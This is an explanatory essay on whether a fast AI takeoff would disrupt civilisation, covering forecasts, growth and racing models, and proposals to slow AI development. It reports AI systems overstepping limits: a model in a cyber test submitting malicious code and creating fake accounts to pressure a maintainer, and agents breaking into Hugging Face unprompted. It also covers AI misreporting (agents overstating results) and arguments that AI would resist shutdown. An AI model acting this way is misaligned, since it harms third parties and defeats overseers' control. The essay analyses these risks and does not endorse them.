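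Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths in *AI 2027* with those that AI completes 80 per cent of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. The scenario's figures were more than 110 times too high, and the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. This is good evidence that AI does far worse on messy work than on benchmarks, but weaker evidence against the scenario, because its graph tracked METR's benchmark. On that benchmark, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress almost exactly matched what their 2025 model implied, but was only two thirds as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error.

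### What larger groups expect

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general questions (METR, 2025). Participants estimated the probability that effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

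METR's later finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the question. The two years would have to begin by January 2027, and the pace would have to average three times the old one. If it were only twice as fast in 2027, it would have to be four times as fast in 2028.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about consequences. For each of the survey's four extreme events, which included a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of world energy use within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration, partly because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

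Newer surveys reach many more people but ask less directly about a takeoff. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Both dates are two decades later than the AI Futures Project expects a similar milestone. Strictly, the question was when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed, which could be some time after it did.

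The panel's short-term forecasts have proved too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round that asked about a very hard programming test. The median expert expected a score of 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after that round closed, though on a set of only 15 problems.

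Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the 8 per cent less weight, but not to adopt the leaders' view of a takeoff. Someone can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that there won't be a runaway acceleration in research.

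In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Company researchers see more internal evidence, but they have also chosen careers that make more sense if AI is about to become very powerful. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal connections or recommendations, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

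Small changes to a model's inputs can also move its dates by years. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double, from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length that full coding automation would require from three years of human work to one. If AI could reliably do 1.5-hour tasks at the time and the doublings continued at a steady rate, the old values would put full coding automation in late 2031 and the new ones in late 2029. His own model gives earlier dates because it lets the doublings speed up.

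A single outcome will be weak evidence of which group judged the odds better. If the threefold acceleration happens, it will favour the experts' forecast of 20 per cent over the superforecasters' 8 per cent by a factor of 2.5, and if it doesn't, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.15. Evidence that arrives before the outcome is known may be more useful. When METR asked both groups to suppose that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median forecast rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' stayed at about 20 per cent.

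## Would a steep rise in AI ability disrupt a whole civilisation?

A steep rise in AI ability shows up first in companies' own tests, mostly in coding and research. It can disrupt a civilisation only if it affects armies, governments, laboratories or labour markets, and some of those are much easier to affect than others.

### Fast algorithms, slow economy

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad ability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Since the self-improvement loop needs only narrow ability, a company's AI could become superhuman at designing training methods but remain mediocre at running a hospital. They consider this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a lack of data may hold back other skills.

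Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if the elasticity E is above 1. For broad ability to accelerate as well, Cunningham and colleagues add a second term:

> E + x > 1

Here *x* measures how the benefit to broad ability changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises broad ability less than the last.

Suppose that E is 1.2 and *x* is −0.3, so their sum is 0.9. After algorithmic efficiency has doubled ten times, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, but each 1 per cent gain adds only an eighth as much to broad ability. Broad ability is therefore growing at half its original rate, even though growth in algorithmic efficiency is accelerating.

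Nobody has measured *x*, and Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. A "narrow" acceleration would probably include other work that a program can check, such as much of mathematics and most programming, which already matters to the economy. The acceleration might later spread to other work. Anthropic expects the skills needed for AI research to carry over to the rest of science. Narrow ability can also be dangerous on its own, since a program can check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

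### A century of change in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the best-developed case for severe disruption. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimated that AI's research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies had 2.5 times as many chips to run models on and each chip could do ten times as much work at a given level of ability. This growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI contributes little of it, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows at nearly AI's pace.

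"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. It raises this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, with no self-improvement loop and no growth in training compute, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches humanity's.

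Most of that rise comes from algorithms becoming 10,000 times as efficient, which is a lot to expect without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gains they could explain grew with training compute. If algorithms stopped improving, the extra chips in the scenario would raise total research effort only about 500-fold. A 10,000-fold rise would also require algorithms to become 20 times as efficient, which means improving by about 35 per cent a year for ten years. That rate is far below recent progress, but well above the 9 per cent a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to everything except the two changes that helped large models most. So the argument still holds if algorithmic progress slows severely, though perhaps not in the most severe case.

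To illustrate the effect of a steep rise in AI ability, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thinking doesn't speed up, so they compare this to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

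MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that make more robots. If robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, industry could keep doubling without more workers. Mass-produced technology can become very cheap. The price of solar power, for example, has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, by roughly a quarter each time total capacity doubled. But they expect the explosion to start fairly gradually, because people would have to build the first capable robots.

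One reply to sceptics of a fast takeoff is that a lack of progress in medicine or particle physics wouldn't prevent a century's worth of progress on average, because mathematics and computer science could advance by much more than a century's worth. That may be right, but it weakens the link between fast progress and disruption, because a century of progress in mathematics would upset far fewer institutions than a century of new drugs, weapons and factories.

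### AI that nobody controls

In the most drastic route to disruption, AI systems pursue goals that people didn't intend and can no longer correct. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI progress won't stop at human level.
2. AI that can carry out long and difficult projects will pursue goals persistently, because companies want it to get around obstacles.
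3. Its goals will probably be wrong. Developers can't write goals into a neural network directly. Training strengthens whatever produces good scores, and an AI that wants to help people may score no better than one that only wants the score.
4. An AI with almost any goal can achieve more with extra resources, and little once people switch it off. It therefore has a reason to take resources and resist being switched off.
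5. If it is far more capable than people, it will succeed.

Speed is most harmful at the third step, where it leaves developers less time to discover the wrong goals and train them away. Suppose it takes three months to study a model properly. A company that builds one generation a year can finish studying each model before it starts the next. If it builds one a month, and each generation helps to train the following one, a flaw can pass through three generations before anyone understands it. Anthropic describes a similar danger, in which the occasional misbehaviour of today's models becomes more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

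The third step is also the most disputed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person. If ordinary training already produces decent values, wrong goals are far from certain. But he remains very worried about future models, whose work people may not be able to check.

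Another objection is that AI is too unreliable to take over anything. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that we are protected from a sudden takeover for now because agents can't dependably do what they can do at their best. A plan with 50 steps, each of which succeeds 95 per cent of the time, works only 8 per cent of the time if the agent can't recover from mistakes. The protection is temporary, as Skorburg says, and a fast takeoff would shorten it. If each step succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, the same plan would work 95 per cent of the time.

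There is some evidence of models exceeding their limits. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

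This shows a model pursuing an assigned goal past limits that it could often recognise when asked separately. It isn't evidence that the model wanted power for itself, because the institute had asked it to hack something. Anthropic was at first inclined to blame its test settings for other incidents of this kind. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a letter in which the company told Congress that those incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim it later withdrew.

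In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) links the change to cyberattacks that Anthropic's models had carried out during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, hidden misalignment in everything it does. If one does, the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

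In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

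For a takeoff, the reason for the low risk matters more than the rating, because a steep rise in ability would remove the protection that Jurkovic and colleagues relied on most. Safeguards would have to improve just as fast to replace it, and it would be hard to tell whether they had. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the existing tests.

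None of this justifies a precise probability of catastrophe. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Elsewhere he put the threat to human existence above 50 per cent. Such different figures from one expert show little more than that he takes the danger seriously.

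### A small group takes power

AI that does exactly what its owners want could also help them seize control of a country. Rulers have always depended on other people: a coup needs soldiers who obey, and a dictatorship needs officials and workers who keep working. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself.

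Disruption might begin with a company or government that gets well ahead in AI and keeps its best models for itself, as many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. It could use them to watch opponents, break into their computers and, as Anthropic warns, manipulate people with messages tailored to each individual. If AI then ran the administration and the weapons, the company or government would no longer need anyone else's cooperation, so strikes and mass resignations, which have brought down many governments, would have no effect.

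A fast takeoff turns a group's short lead into a large one. If AI makes ten years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, a group that is six months ahead leads by five years of progress at the ordinary pace, which is more than separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Rivals would have very little time to catch up, or even to find out that they were behind.

Soldiers and police are still human, and a government could send them to stop a company that used its lead in AI to threaten the state. Rivals can also steal a model much faster than they can develop one. The group best placed to turn a lead in AI into political power is probably one that already commands part of a state, and it would still need some human cooperation until machines could do the soldiers' work.

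### New weapons and war

Faster research also produces weapons faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention engineered diseases, drone swarms and technologies nobody has thought of yet. The harm could come from a small group that gains the means to kill millions, or from a state that attacks because it fears what its enemy will soon have.

In the first case, the critical period is between a new attack and the defence against it. Computer security offers an early example. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to find flaws in their own software, and in the first weeks it found more than 10,000 serious ones. Defenders are now limited by how quickly they can repair flaws rather than by how quickly they can find them. A takeoff would widen this gap wherever AI can invent an attack in days but people need months to install the defence.

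Causing mass deaths may be harder with a disease than with software, because an attacker has to grow and test something in a laboratory, and that slow physical work is a real protection. AI companies also try to block such uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced by Mowshowitz that the company had seen and stopped possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Defenders can use AI too, and they got access to Mythos Preview first.

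Rapid AI progress would give states a reason to act early against their rivals. A government can negotiate if it expects to be safe for 20 years, but it may think waiting is riskier than acting if it expects a rival to be able to disable its nuclear forces within a year. Leaders would also have less time for each decision. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba in 1962, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Leaders could start a war because they believed a rival's weapon would soon work, even if it never did.

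### Work and institutions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the fourth route, which requires neither a hostile AI nor a hostile group. In this route, AI becomes more capable and widely used, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to live.

Speed can turn a manageable change into a crisis even if the same number of people lose their jobs. Suppose AI eventually displaces 30 per cent of workers, and each takes two years to find other work. If this happens over 30 years, 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs each year, and about 2 per cent are out of work because of AI at any time. If it happens over three years, about 20 per cent are out of work at once, which is close to US unemployment at the worst point of the Great Depression.

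The example assumes that people can find other work. If AI can do the new jobs too, a slower transition only delays the same result, and people's living standards would then depend on whether governments share out what AI produces. Governments could probably afford to, because an economy where AI does most of the work would be very rich. But a parliament might need several years to agree on a new tax and benefit system, and three years of mass unemployment could bring down the government trying to build it.

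Other institutions have similar limits. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election earlier than the constitution allows. It relates this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of trials, AI that makes the laboratory work a hundred times as fast only cuts the total from ten years to just over six. Such delays protect patients from untested drugs, but they would also leave courts and regulators years behind the technology they were supposed to control.

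### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against rapid disruption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their examples of normal technology include electricity and the internet, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can advance very fast while changes in how people work still take decades.

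Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, for reasons similar to those that delayed the gains from electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory, which took nearly 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill people and regulators want proof of safety. They also expect many human jobs to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI systems.

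Anthropic gives them some support. In June it said that today's models were still at an early stage of spreading through the wider economy. Even inside the company, human code review became a new bottleneck once AI was writing much of the code.

These delays affect AI that still needs people to fit it into their work and check the results. AI that could do a whole job might spread faster, because a company could give it tasks much as it would a new employee. It might also help with the kind of redesign that factories needed to make good use of electricity. The electricity example is therefore a good guide to AI used as a tool but a less certain guide to AI that does whole jobs, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's critics mostly expect.

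Slow adoption also protects against some routes to disruption better than others. It gives workers and governments time to adjust to job losses, but it does much less to protect a power station from an AI that breaks in, because the station can be attacked whether or not it has adopted AI. It also doesn't hold back AI companies. SiliconANGLE reported that in August Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. If a takeoff happens inside such a company, the rest of the economy could look ordinary until very late.

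Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to fears of an AI takeover by arguing that intelligence isn't the same as power. A very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor what it does and keep the ability to stop it. This is a good reason to invest in such controls, and it counts against the assumption that a more intelligent system would automatically take over. The argument is less reassuring as a forecast, because companies have strong commercial reasons to give their agents more access. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts were about these same controls at one of the companies that talk most about safety.

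### Disruption without a takeoff

People might also lose control of their civilisation without any sudden event. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, that reason would weaken, as it has in some countries funded by oil. People who mattered less to the economy would also find it harder to defend their political influence, and by then AI might produce much of the news and culture they used to understand what was happening.

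People could lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. A company that replaces its managers with better AI managers makes more money, and one that refuses may lose its customers. Each decision is sensible for the person who makes it, but together these decisions reduce human influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI.

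People who warn that humans will slowly lose influence to AI probably underrate how much the public can do while it still has votes and property. Democracies have restricted profitable activities before, including child labour, and a slow loss of influence would give voters many elections in which to object. The argument is stronger if competition between countries makes each one afraid to act alone. It is also stronger if small disruptions accumulate, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes, until society collapses after an event it would once have survived.

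Disruption therefore doesn't require a fast takeoff, although it may require continued progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If AI stopped improving while people were still better at important work, employers and governments would continue to need them. Anthropic expects institutional upheaval even if AI stays at its mid-2026 level, but that would be a much smaller change than the permanent loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

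A fast takeoff is also not enough to disrupt a whole civilisation. The gains could stay limited to a narrow range of abilities, or the resulting AI could remain under control in a world where no one uses it to seize power. The main effect of a fast takeoff on all four routes is to leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. More time would help most against hidden misalignment and sudden unemployment. It would help less against gradual disempowerment, where people may have decades but never see a clear reason to act. A civilisation could even get through a takeoff safely and then slowly lose control, because AI would do almost everything better than people and every organisation would have a reason to let it.

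## What would decide whether a civilisation gets through?

A civilisation can survive a takeoff if it finds and corrects the dangerous faults in its AI before the AI is capable enough for those faults to ruin the civilisation. Suppose that, at today's pace of research, dangerous AI is 48 months away and finding and correcting its faults will take 36 months. The civilisation has 12 months to spare. The table shows how that margin changes if AI makes research four times as fast. All the figures are invented.

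| What AI speeds up fourfold | Months until dangerous AI | Months of safety work | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 36 | +12 |
| Capability research only | 12 | 36 | −24 |
| Capability research and all safety work | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| The same, except for 12 months of safety work that can't go faster | 12 | 18 | −6 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because some safety work involves watching how a model behaves over months of use, or getting a law passed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In this example, even if AI finished the rest of the safety work instantly, the civilisation would have no time to spare.

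If one cautious developer controlled all AI research, it could simply slow down. Several competing developers may find that much harder.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

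Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

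> s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Having more teams reduces safety, because a team that would probably lose anyway has little to lose by taking fewer precautions.

The table uses the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
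|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because teams can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has little hope of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by taking bigger risks. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. This result is uncomfortable for today's AI industry, where the leading developers are close in capability and publish their test scores.

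Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes the race ends with the first success, so it leaves out disasters caused by teams that come second. It also assumes all teams judge the risk correctly, whereas real developers disagree about it enormously, and the most optimistic one may take the fewest precautions. Finally, it assumes precautions always slow a team down, but they could help a team win if customers and staff preferred careful companies.

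Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bets on that possibility, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to the front to set an example also makes its rivals race faster. Both effects are probably real. Recruitment may well spread easy precautions, but is less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

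### Inventions that ruin their inventors

Nick Bostrom (2019) presents a more general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no world authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the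 death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom describes four ways for this to happen:

- Mass destruction becomes easy, as if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- Powerful states gain by using a destructive weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first can't be hit back.
- Millions of people each do a little harm that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming.
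- A technology has a hidden danger that nobody notices in time.

An AI race most resembles the case of the powerful states. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to rule it out. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler would not wait.

Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more fragile. He has seen no data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. The lack of a trend is good evidence against a gradual rise in danger, but weak evidence against danger from a single sudden discovery. His worry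 about policy is harder to answer, because Bostrom's hypothesis gives no date or probability and no period of survival could refute it. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true and says only that nobody should be confident it is false.

The safeguards may also do as much harm as the danger they are meant to prevent. Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives, which leaves extremely effective policing and global governance. A government able to watch everyone could become a permanent tyranny, and harsh policing might create more people who want to destroy it. Controlling AI may require less drastic measures, at least for now, because only a few companies have enough chips to build the leading models. A government can inspect data centres without watching every citizen. That advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model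 requires.

### Which pressures would another species share?

In the film *Contact*, an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wishes we had the aliens' answer.

Some of the pressures on AI developers come from human institutions, such as stock markets, competition law and the rivalry between the United States and China. Another species might have none of them. If its members all wanted the same outcome, enmity in the racing model would be zero and no team would cut corners. A species with a single government might have only one team.

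But rivalry itself may be common. Natural selection produces competition between living things almost everywhere on Earth. Even ants, which cooperate closely within their colonies, often fight other colonies. A species that evolved in the same way would probably have competing groups too, though this is a guess based on one planet.

A civilisation can make an honest mistake even without rivals. Bostrom's hidden-danger category covers only cases in which well-coordinated people would still go ahead because they wrongly expected the benefits to outweigh the harms. A peaceful species could build AI with a fault that none of its tests revealed. The species would have a better chance of stopping when it noticed something wrong, but it would have to notice in time. The difficulty of understanding a mind more capable than one's own therefore seems the pressure most likely to affect every civilisation,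 and competition makes it worse wherever rivals exist.

### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American reported that the company gave few specifics, but used treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading developers would have to take part and be able to prove that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

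Amodei (2026) made a more definite call on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

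He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have.
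2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly did the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The second step might need waivers from US competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government.

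On 30 November, Amodei proposed laws to back this up, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait. It also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the delay.

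A waiting period lengthens each round of the loop. In the earlier example with six-month rounds, a gain in research ability could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Adding three months to each round lowers that maximum to about 1.7-fold. The gain still compounds, but people have more time to study each model.

The AI Futures Project estimated the delays with its own model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians, all of them very uncertain:

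| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait are generous, since they assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research would continue. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All of these measures would gain far less time than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

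### Limits that others can check

Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, and people dispute whether the company has crossed it, which shows how much such rules depend on judgement. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but expects their decisions to be disputed because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

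He prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. A cap would also create a shortage of chips for experiments, which seems the most likely constraint on automated researchers. If better algorithms drive most progress, as Kaplan reports, limiting only the largest training runs would do less. Inspectors would still have to tell research apart from serving customers, since the same chips can do both.

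In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators inside companies can enforce anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government and the threat of huge fines. Evaluators who earn a fraction of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn may end up applying for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved as auditor. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators legal powers and independent pay, but a weaker one against having them at all, because METR's visit has already given outsiders their best evidence about Anthropic's pace.

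In the racing model, the information that evaluators publish could be dangerous, because rivals who learn that they are close may cut safety further. But no company will keep to an agreement if it can't see whether the others do. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing whether each company follows the agreed limits and keeping the details of its abilities confidential.

### The case against slowing down

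A company that pauses alone may achieve very little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. If the new front-runner were less careful, the pause could increase the danger.

The same problem arises between countries. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Delay would also mean more deaths if he is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

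Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing, which raised $81 billion on 19 November. Amodei's proposals would also require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, so the two countries need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Amodei's smaller steps are easier to start, but they can't provide more time than the US lead allows. Amodei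 mentions that the US already has a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Could AI do the safety research?

If AI can speed up safety research as much as capability research, a fast takeoff needn't mean that less safety work gets done before dangerous AI arrives. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. For safety research to keep up, AI has to become useful for it before becoming dangerous, and companies have to use scarce chips for it that could otherwise help them get ahead of competitors.

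People also have to be able to trust the results, which may be the hardest condition to meet. AI does best at research that a computer can score quickly. Researchers can confirm within hours that a training method is faster, but a safety method can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to try. The method that Anthropic's agents found for one safety problem didn't transfer cleanly to large models, and agents in Epoch AI's tests overstated weak results. An AI with hidden goals would have an even stronger reason to mislead the people checking it, because an honest result might lead them to retrain it.

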